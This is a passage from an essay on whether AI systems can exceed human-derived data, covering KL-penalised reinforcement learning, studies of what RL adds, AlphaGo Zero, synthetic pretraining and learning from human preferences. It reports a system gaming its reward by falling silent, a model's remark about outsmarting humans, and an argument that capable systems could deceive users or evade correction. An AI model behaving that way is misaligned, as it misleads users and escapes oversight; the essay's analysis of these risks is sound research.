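Demski hopes it will come from better judgement at each layer. How much better the judgement must be depends on q. Suppose the improved value function at each layer lets through a share r of the catastrophic outputs, and selection then makes the survivors up to 1/q times as likely. If the first base distribution has a probability of catastrophe c, the limit after k layers is:

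c × (r / q)^k

Risk falls from layer to layer only if r is smaller than q. With q = 0.1, if the value function catches 80 per cent of catastrophes, the limit on risk still doubles at each layer, so a limit that starts at one in a million reaches 1 after 20 layers instead of six. If it catches 95 per cent, the limit halves at each layer. Halving the risk with each QAS, as Demski suggests, therefore requires a detection rate of 95 per cent at every layer.

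That rate may be hard to keep up. Early layers remove the catastrophes that are easiest to spot, so later layers are left mainly with those that several judges have already missed. Judgement then has to improve from layer to layer to catch the same share.

### Prediction and imitation

So far the base distribution has been whatever people would do. A language model learns its distribution by predicting text, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting people can take more ability than being one of them. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The page's author only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicts the factors from the product has to factorise it, which is extremely hard. The model also has to predict scientific results that nobody could have foreseen, and to predict, one token at a time, passages that writers spent days on. It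 even has to work out which mistakes people will make, though people make them without trying.

The training objective, then, doesn't limit a model to human ability, but we can't infer from this how well a particular model will perform. Lists of prime factors are rare in the training data, so a model that can't factorise large numbers is penalised very little, and one with limited computing power reduces its error more by learning common patterns. Copying the steps of a person's reasoning, including the systematic errors, is often the way to predict it with the least computation.

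Ability beyond the human level might also stay hidden. A model able to play better chess than any grandmaster could still continue a grandmaster's game with the move the grandmaster would have made, blunders included. A different prompt can help. If the training data gives each game's result before its moves, a prompt that starts with a win for White will produce games that White won. Like a quantilizer, this limits how much more likely any game can become. If White wins 40 per cent of the games, a perfect predictor given this prompt makes no complete game more than 2.5 times as likely as it would be without the prompt. A prompt that claims a player far stronger than any in the data might produce better chess, but the model would be extrapolating how such a player would move, and no limit based on human games would apply.

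### Staying close to an imitator

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, they often penalise it for moving too far from the base model, as measured by KL divergence. Like a quantilizer's limit, the penalty is meant to ensure that behaviour very unlikely under the base model stays unlikely after training. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty gives much less protection when the base model is only an imitation of people the developers trust.

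Suppose the trusted engineers never leave the handrail off a footbridge. A limited number of their drawings can't establish this, so a model that has learned from those drawings gives the omission a probability of one in a thousand. A system that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite divergence from the engineers, because it sometimes leaves off the handrail, which they never do.

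The gap matters more once the system is optimised for reward. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people will behave as usual until some unprecedented event, then do whatever earns the most reward. Past behaviour is no evidence against this hypothesis, because the event hasn't happened yet. If its program is Δ bits longer than the program for ordinary behaviour, its weight stays at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the ordinary hypothesis. When the event occurs, the system can switch to near-maximal reward while diverging from the imitator by only about Δ bits.

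The size of Δ depends on how simple the event and the reward rule are. More human data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that have yet to occur, and this happens very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. A copy of Mixtral played a student, and the system in training played a teacher who earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The system had a fixed total KL budget for each conversation, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With a budget of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then tended to send empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The system used most of its budget in the first few turns, after which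 silence was the natural continuation. With 10 nats, it stayed silent less consistently. Another language model judged the unmodified Mixtral to be the better teacher in 89 per cent of comparisons with the 20-nat version.

A budget of 10 nats allows roughly what a quantilizer could do with q = 1/22,000, or with a little over four rounds at q = 0.1. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a shy student with silence. If they are right, the system stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats away from the people the imitator had learned from. Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect, so a small divergence per token isn't reassuring.

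The theory concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and the experiment's result, a silent teacher, is much less serious than a catastrophe. The theorem also relies on reward-maximising behaviour usually being simple, which the experiment didn't test. But the weakness is relevant to any layered scheme that uses distillation, because each distilled model imitates the process before it. The model has to give some probability to actions the earlier process would never take, and the next round of selection can find them.

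Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that errs toward underestimating how likely trusted people are to take each action. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about how those people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the hypotheses is correct, a system that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

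The drawback is that the system depends more on people. An earlier theorem by Cohen and other colleagues shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum, so requests become rarer, but they may never stop. If the probability at step t were t^(−0.4), the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the expected number of requests would grow without limit. The method could also hold back a very capable system, and Cohen and colleagues promise only "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

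### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Most experiments on this question compare a language model before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Accuracy on the first attempt nearly always rises. Researchers disagree about whether the trained model can solve problems that the original could not, or only solves the same problems more often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and were scored by pass@k, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds.

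| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

First-attempt accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, but the range of problems the model could solve shrank slightly. After training, another version of the model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The original had solved the same 19 and four more.

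A weak model can score well if it is allowed many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would hit a given answer about 64 per cent of the time. For this reason, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating such scores as a perfect measure of reasoning. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. After they excluded one unclear case, five of the remaining six problems had at least one sound solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

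They argue that language offers too many possible outputs for a system to search from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. Training therefore has to start from a model that already produces sensible text, and it mostly strengthens what that model happens to try. They found that distillation from a stronger model did widen the range of problems the smaller network could solve, so the network's size and design weren't the limit.

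Later comparisons mostly agree with Yue and colleagues. Wu and colleagues gave models up to thousands of attempts per question. They found that one heavily trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. An earlier version from the same project raised first-attempt success on hard graph-colouring puzzles from 12 to 96 per cent, yet both it and its starting model solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

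Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with the versions they had started from, and divided the gains into those from finishing before the length limit, those from answering more reliably, and those from solving new problems. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, just 3.5 per cent held up when Yang ran more attempts or read the solutions. These findings are limited because all 20 models had started from versions that could already reason at length, and because the comparison used only eight attempts per problem, though the repeat tests partly make up for the small number of attempts.

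### Why training stops at the edge, and how it can continue

A common training method, GRPO, explains part of this pattern. It samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

Training makes an answer more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning its reward is above the group's average. If every answer in the group fails, every reward is zero and so is every advantage. The model then learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Training therefore has the least effect on the problems that would extend the model's range.

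One remedy is to reward partial success. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built puzzles from an old computer game in which players sort robots by patterns on coloured tape. They wrote the puzzles in a new programming language, so the model couldn't have seen solutions in its training text. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary training didn't help. Sun and colleagues then rewarded programs for each test they passed, and once a few programs were close to correct, went back to rewarding only complete success. For about 450 more training steps the model solved under 1 per cent of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent, including on puzzles it hadn't trained on.

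This is the clearest case in these experiments of reinforcement learning taking a model beyond what its starting version could do in practice. The training signal came from automatic tests rather than human solutions, although people wrote the puzzle generator and chose the order of training. On a separate set of tasks about simulating bouncing balls, models trained by Sun and colleagues handled harder versions and combinations of familiar features, but did badly when the solution needed a different idea.

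Cai and colleagues used a teacher instead. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on the teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. A few examples were enough to make whole groups of problems learnable. But the new ideas came from the teacher, so this result is stronger evidence that fresh input at each layer helps than that layers can go beyond their data unaided.

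### New solutions from familiar steps

Even where reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable, it may do more than make the model's likely outputs more likely. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent with training. A sampling method that favours outputs already likely under the original model gave no consistent gain on these problems. Zhang and colleagues then generated answers with the original model, substituting the trained model's choice only where the two models' most likely next tokens differed. Replacing about 4 per cent of tokens in this way raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent.

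Making the original model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, produced some of the improvement, raising its accuracy to 13.2 per cent. The rest depended mainly on later choices that the original model wouldn't have favoured. A system can apparently get much better by changing a few decisions that affect everything after them.

It is less clear whether a system can also combine skills in new ways. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught copies of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the answer, or either way at random. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the models with one method reached about 50 or 60 per cent accuracy. The model with both methods learned when to use each and reached at least 95 per cent. No new method appeared in any of the experiments.

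*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models handled more numbers than they had practised with and wrote expressions with structures they hadn't seen in training, apparently by reusing solutions to smaller parts. But *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately nearly always failed on problems that needed both. They had some success when the skills were closely related and they had practised both enough.

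Reinforcement learning may extend a model's abilities further on tasks with many steps. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models that act repeatedly and see the results, for example by writing code, running it and correcting it. The trained models solved more tasks than the originals at every number of attempts tested, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found for single answers. Yue and colleagues had suggested that this multi-step training might achieve more.

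The trained models' advantage came mainly from recovering from errors and keeping going, rather than from better individual steps. When Zhu and colleagues put both versions of a model in the same situation, the trained one chose the better action in only 47 per cent of coding cases and 43 per cent of cases in a simple grid game. When they first inserted a mistake, it chose better in about two thirds of cases. With a tight limit on the number of steps, its advantage shrank and sometimes disappeared.

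Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the original model was to produce the trained model's work. The original model gave single actions fairly ordinary probabilities, but small differences multiply over a long task. For complete successful runs, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities averaged about 228, compared with 26 for the original model's own successes. In natural logarithms, 228 means a run was about 10^99 times as likely under the trained model. A quantilizer would need 99 rounds at q = 0.1 to raise a probability that much. Part of the difference may come from harmless changes of wording, which also affect the ratio.

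This helps to reconcile the two sides of the dispute. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps, and a model picks a suitable step 90 per cent of the time. Every step is well within its ability, but it will complete the proof only about once in 10^46 attempts. If training makes each step 99.9 per cent reliable, the model will succeed more than a third of the time. The proof was arguably in the original distribution, but nobody could have drawn enough samples to find it.

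The same arithmetic applies to harmful plans. A plan that the original model would almost never complete can become routine after training, even if each step looks normal. At divergences as large as those Zhu and colleagues measured, closeness to the original model doesn't guarantee that such a plan stays rare.

### Mathematics that no person had found

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and most of the problems have known answers. In 2026, much stronger models settled questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades.

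In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

The 1939 Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another. Each map has a determinant that describes how it stretches space around each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026),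 noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. To check a counterexample of this kind, a mathematician calculates the determinant and confirms that two different inputs give the same output.

Both models began with human text, and both found something no person had. So, at least in mathematics, learning from people doesn't limit a system to what the best of them have done. The results don't show which part of training made the difference, or whether the original models had a tiny chance of producing the same work. Since a language model gives every text some chance, that possibility puts no useful limit on what training can achieve.

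Human data is still an important source of this ability, because the models learned definitions, notation and methods of proof from mathematicians. If brute force was unlikely to find the Jacobian counterexample, some sense of where to look probably helped, and the models likely got it from human mathematics. A system that had never read human mathematics might have found the same counterexample, but these results are no evidence that it would.

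These mathematical results also provide little evidence about authority. Erdős and other mathematicians chose the questions, but the answers didn't depend on anyone's preferences. A calculation can show whether a determinant is constant, but that kind of calculation can't settle which bridge a town's residents would prefer.

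## What systems trained without human examples can do

The mathematical results of 2026 leave open whether a system could become as competent without human examples. Other researchers have tested this more directly by removing such examples from training, but each time they kept something that came from people, such as a set of rules, an automatic checker or a model already trained on text. So far, the systems that relied least on people are either very narrow or very weak.

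### Go from the rules alone

The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely from games against itself (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017).

The program's neural network takes a position and gives two outputs: a probability for each possible move and a prediction of who will win. It starts with random settings, so the first games are nonsense. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search through 1,600 simulated continuations, and the search usually favours better moves than the network alone would. After the game, training adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

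(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the actual result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted. π(a) and p(a) are the probabilities that the search and the network, respectively, gave move a. A small term, omitted here, keeps the network's weights from growing too large. If the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent and the search raises it to 60 per cent, training pushes the network's probability towards 60 per cent, and the next search starts from a better guess.

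AlphaGo Zero's training is close to Christiano's amplification, with a search in place of the person. The rules of Go also provide an exact way to judge results, which Demski's layers lack. Each new version of the network plays 400 games against the best version so far and replaces it only if it wins more than 55 per cent. Because winning is the goal itself rather than a proxy for it, developers can optimise for it as hard as they like without running into Goodhart's law.

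After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier program, AlphaGo Lee, by 100 games to none. AlphaGo Lee had learned partly from human games, trained for several months, and defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games. AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed features, so this match doesn't show how much difference the human games made.

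For a cleaner comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human players' moves. It chose the human move 60.4 per cent of the time, more often than any earlier program or AlphaGo Zero's own network. It also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger. Predicting experts' mistakes doesn't help a network win. The comparison shows a limit on imitation, but it doesn't show that human games are a bad place to start, because the imitator never went on to play against itself.

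AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It learned ladders, which are long capturing sequences that beginners learn early, only late in its training.

People still chose the game and supplied its rules, a scoring method, a network design borrowed from image recognition, and the fact that the board is a grid that can be rotated or reflected. But they supplied no example games or opinions about moves. In Go, then, a system's competence need not come from human-derived data or be limited by it.

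AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples because it could quickly play millions of games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need about 1,300 years to play the 4.9 million games it used. A computer can simulate Go perfectly, but a bridge simulator only approximates steel, soil and wind, and nobody can build millions of real bridges to correct it.

### Data from random programs

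AlphaGo Zero can only play Go. To build more general systems, some researchers train models on data that has structure but isn't about anything, hoping the models learn ways to find patterns in any kind of data.

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) makes training data by passing random characters through neural networks with random settings. The output is meaningless but has regularities. For example, a character that is common near the start will probably be common near the end. Computation can add structure that a model can learn, even though it can't add information to a random input.

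There is a mathematical reason to expect this to help with unfamiliar data. Suppose a generator picks a source c with probability w(c), and that source then produces a sequence x with probability p_c(x). The overall probability of x, written m(x), is the sum of w(c) p_c(x) over all sources. No term in the sum is negative, so m(x) is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms gives:

−log₂ m(x) ≤ −log₂ p_c(x) + log₂(1/w(c))

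The left side is the number of bits that an ideal predictor trained on the generator's output would need to encode x. That is at most log₂(1/w(c)) more than a predictor that knew the true source would need. If the generator picks that source one time in a million, the penalty is about 20 bits in total, regardless of the sequence's length. A model could therefore predict data well without having been shown anything like it, as long as the generator could have produced that data.

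The penalty is small only for simple sources. A program that produced the text of the web would have to contain a great deal of information about history, geography and people, so a random generator would almost never produce it. A model can't learn which city is the capital of France from random computation, and has to get that from text or some other record of the world.

Bloem trained a model on random computation alone and tested it on six simple datasets. The model predicted all six better than chance, and larger models did better. On some but not all of them, it also beat a method that counts which characters tend to follow the previous few. People supplied only the generator and the network's design, not any data. The resulting competence is general but slight, since the model can only pick up patterns within a sequence. With further training on real data, it learned faster and generalised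 better than a model that started from scratch.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) studied which skills generated data can teach. They trained small models first on the output of simple algorithms, such as correctly nested brackets or sorted lists, and then on a separate task. When the task was to retrieve one value from a list of 30 labelled values, training on brackets first raised the score from 10 to 98 per cent. The benefits disappeared when the researchers shuffled the first-stage sequences, keeping the symbols but destroying their order.

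After training on a little generated data, larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, needed 55 per cent of the usual amount of ordinary text to predict it as well as models trained without generated data. They needed 67 per cent for code and 86 per cent for mathematics.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of changing grids before the usual training on text. A small random network sets the rule for how each cell in a grid changes based on its neighbours. Every sequence has a different rule, so a model that predicts the next grid has to work out the rule from the earlier grids. The models trained on 164 million tokens of grid data, followed in the largest experiment by 98 billion tokens of text, about 600 times as much.

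In most tests, the extra stage lowered perplexity by 4 to 6 per cent. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 is like a choice between 20 equally likely tokens, and a 5 per cent reduction would bring it down to 19. Using the automata as the first stage worked better than using ten times as much human text. Gains on reasoning tests were uneven. On a broad set of tasks, the success rate within four attempts rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent. On school mathematics, the rate within 32 attempts rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent, and on a programming test there was no reliable gain.

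Most of the benefit came from the model's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. Models trained on automata had many more components that detect earlier occurrences of the current token, which helps with any sequence that repeats. Jiang and colleagues found that the layers thought to store facts helped with ordinary language, whereas Lee and colleagues got better results on web text after resetting those layers. Both teams discarded what their models had learned about individual tokens, because a pattern of cells doesn't correspond to any word.

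So part of what a language model needs isn't specific to language or to people, which gives modest support to Garrabrant's idea that good reasoning may have a core that isn't human. But the method still uses human data, and developers have to look at that data to choose the best automata. Lee and colleagues measured complexity by how far a standard program could compress the data. The automata that helped most were complex ones for web text, which is hard to compress, and simpler ones for code, which is easier to compress.

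### Tasks that a model sets itself

Another way to reduce human input is to start with a model trained on human data and then stop giving it problems written by people. AlphaProof, a mathematics program from DeepMind, partly followed this approach. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, then produced 100 million more by working with a program that checks each step. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

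*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed human-written problems altogether. In its system, one language model sets and solves programming tasks, and Python checks the answers. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might double a number and add one, so an input of 3 gives 7. The model may have to predict the 7, find an input that produces it, or write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. The only example people provided was a program that returns its input unchanged.

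The model earns a reward for each correct solution and another for setting useful tasks. If it solves a task in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for setting that task is:

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

A task that the model solves in one of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, and one that it solves in seven of eight earns 0.125. Tasks that it never solves or always solves earn nothing, so the model learns to set tasks that are hard but solvable.

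Zhao and colleagues tested the system on three sets of programming problems and six sets of mathematics problems, none of which it had used in training. The table gives the average percentages of correct answers before and after training.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
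| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

The gains in mathematics are striking because the model practised only on programs. Overall gains depended heavily on the starting model, with Llama gaining 3.2 points and the largest Qwen model 13.2. Each score comes from a single attempt per problem, so the results don't show whether the training added new abilities or made existing ones more reliable.

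It is less clear that self-set tasks are better than human ones. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model trained on self-set tasks scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-chosen problems, but that model had started from the general version of Qwen. When both methods started from the general version, training on self-set tasks produced a score of 46.8 per cent, and training on 57,000 human-chosen problems produced 48.6. Human-chosen problems also gave slightly better results with Llama. With the Coder version, self-set tasks produced 50.4 per cent, compared with 44.3 for the best alternative. On this evidence, a model that has already learned from people can do about as well without human problems as with them.

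The "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training. People supplied the programming language, the three kinds of task, the checks on each task, the reward formula and, most importantly, the text and code the starting model had learned from.

That text also gives the model knowledge of people. During a programming task, the Llama version wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Nothing in the self-set programming tasks called for this, so the idea very likely came from pretraining. The passage illustrates a difficulty for Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal, because training a model only on technical problems doesn't remove what it learned about people beforehand. A single odd passage isn't evidence of a plan. Zhao and colleagues concluded that such systems still need human oversight.

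### Experience as a source of data

Running a program in Python can show whether it works, but Python can't test a medicine. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should get most of their data by acting in the world and observing what happens. David Silver was AlphaGo Zero's lead author, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

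Silver and Sutton object mainly to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. An engineer might give a low rating to an unfamiliar bridge design that would have lasted two centuries, and a system trained on such ratings would learn to avoid that design. Silver and Sutton would instead reward the system for measured results, such as a material's strength or a student's exam marks. People can still provide the measurement, for example by eating a cake and saying that it was good, because they are then reporting a result rather than predicting it from the recipe.

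"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that an AI system that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have relied on Newton's mechanics. People needed experiments to move beyond each of these ideas. A system that couldn't test what it had learned from people would keep repeating their errors, however capable it was.

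The 2026 mathematical results refute their claim that systems trained in today's human-centred way can't go beyond existing human knowledge. AlphaProof, one of their own main examples, also began with human proofs. Their argument that human ratings limit how well a system can perform is more convincing.

Advocates of learning from experience acknowledge that it has drawbacks. Real trials take time, so a system that designs drugs can't practise as fast as one that plays Go. Systems that develop their own ways of thinking may be harder to understand, and those that act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

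Someone also has to decide which measurements to reward. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function with two levels. If a user said "improve my fitness", a neural network might turn this into a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's later satisfaction would then adjust how the network combines these measurements. A small amount of human data could therefore direct a large amount of learning, and people would keep their authority without their data limiting what the system could do.

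Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this leaves the choice of reward unsolved. If the highest goal is the user's satisfaction, a capable system can pursue it by deceiving or pressuring the user as well as by helping. Silver and Sutton don't promise perfect alignment, but they expect people to correct a bad reward step by step when they see signs of harm. Byrnes agrees that this works on faults developers can see, such as open lying and cheating, but he expects it to fail once systems are capable enough to evade it.

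His objection is stronger against systems that learn from experience than against today's language models, which get most of their habits from human text. A system that learned almost everything from rewards would lack those habits, so if its rewards didn't teach it to care about people, nothing else in its training would. Removing human data could therefore make a system less safe even if it made the system more competent.

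One reader suggested that developers may have to solve much of this problem anyway, because a system that keeps finding ways to cheat its reward won't become extremely capable. That seems plausible when the cheating spoils the work, as when a bridge-design program exploits a bug in its simulator. The argument is less reassuring about a system that builds excellent bridges but misleads the town about their cost.

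### Whether any system has broad competence without human data

Byrnes is confident that a system could become broadly competent without human examples. He points out that small groups of people have invented whole languages, and that humanity developed science and technology without text from an earlier civilisation to learn from. He thinks the brain itself works by a form of reinforcement learning, so a system built like it would need a suitable environment more than a collection of data. This is a good reason to think broad competence is possible without human-derived data. It is much weaker evidence about the resources required, since people started with brains shaped by evolution and then needed thousands of years.

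None of the systems described here had achieved broad competence without human data by late 2026. Silver and Sutton themselves say that programs like AlphaGo Zero never got from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended, real-world ones. Developers turned to human text because it covered so many kinds of task, and nobody has shown that a simulator or a random generator can match that range. Python comes closest among the checkers used so far, but it can only check tasks that a person or model has managed to write as a program.

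Lee and colleagues hope eventually to pretrain models entirely on generated data, then use a small, carefully chosen body of text to teach them what words mean. They leave open whether this would work. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) cites a paper by Cowsik and colleagues from the same year, *Self-play pretraining with zero data*, whose title suggests a similar aim. The most telling test would be to compare such a model with one trained on the whole web, in subjects as different as bridge design and medicine.

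## Whether human data can be confined to the part that learns values

If researchers built a broadly competent system without human examples, it would still need human data to learn what people want. If that data went only into the part of the system that learns values, a town could replace the data on its residents' wishes with a neighbouring town's without changing how well the system designs bridges.

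An engineer can design a system with one component for aims and another for skills, but training can still mix the two in the system's weights. These are the numbers that training adjusts and in which a neural network stores what it learns. An adjustment that teaches a skill can also change what the network tends to use its skills for.

### Learning an aim from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using one neural network to control the robot and another to learn what a person wanted. Nobody demonstrated a backflip or wrote a formula for a good one. The first network, the policy, started with random settings and learned by trial and error in a physics simulator. The second, the reward model, scored the robot's movements. It learned from a person who watched pairs of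 one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair.

The reward model scores every moment of a clip and adds up the scores. The difference between two clips' totals then gives P, the predicted probability that the person will choose the first clip, by the same formula as in the reward models for language described earlier. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss smaller:

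loss = −Σ [μ log P + (1 − μ) log(1 − P)]

The sum runs over all comparisons, and μ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second, and 1/2 for a tie. A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the model gave the chosen clip a probability of 73 per cent, but 1.31 if it gave that clip 27 per cent.

After 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. On eight standard robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. The comparisons defined the goal, and the robot learned most of the skill by practicing in the simulator. But the policy learned only the skill that its goal required. For each new movement, the researchers collected new comparisons and trained a policy on them, so they could reuse the learning method but not the ability it had produced.

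Some of the skill came from people too, because human judgements about what is good can also contain advice on how to achieve it. For a four-legged robot, the researchers asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and it learned better from their answers than from a program that always answered according to the true score. In a racing game, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which helped because an untrained system driving at random hardly ever overtakes anyone.

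The comparisons also had to continue throughout training. When the researchers collected them all at the start, with a program answering in place of a person, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so rallies continued indefinitely. As a policy improves, it reaches situations that the early comparisons didn't cover. This is some of the most direct evidence that collecting human data only at the start may not be enough, although the system was much simpler than a layered one.

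### Working out the aim while helping

In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant act in the same world and share a goal that only the person knows at first. The assistant succeeds by achieving the goal rather than by winning approval, so it has reason to watch the person closely and less reason to deceive them.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger assistance game than earlier researchers had attempted. It takes place in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person sees the plan of a house, but the assistant doesn't. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. The players earn one point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose one for each mistake.

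A standard reinforcement learning method easily built houses when it knew the plan. When it had to guess the plan, it learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses lost points. AssistanceZero separates the two problems. It predicts the plan and the person's next move, then uses a search like AlphaGo Zero's to choose its own move. The search estimates the reward for an action a as:

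expected reward = Σ p(θ | h) R(a, θ)

Here θ is a possible plan, h is everything the assistant has seen so far, and R(a, θ) is the reward for the action if that plan is the right one. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a stone block belongs in a certain place. The expected reward for putting one there is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. If the person then removes a similar block from the same wall, the probability may fall to 20 per cent and the expected reward to −0.6. The assistant then leaves the place empty because its aim has changed, though it can build as well as before.

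Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with one that imitated an experienced human helper. The table shows averages for a simulated person building houses that neither assistant had seen in training.

| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Imitation of a human helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

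Sixteen real people then built a house alone and with each kind of helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. AssistanceZero also reduced the number of actions they needed. It learned from corrections, so after a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

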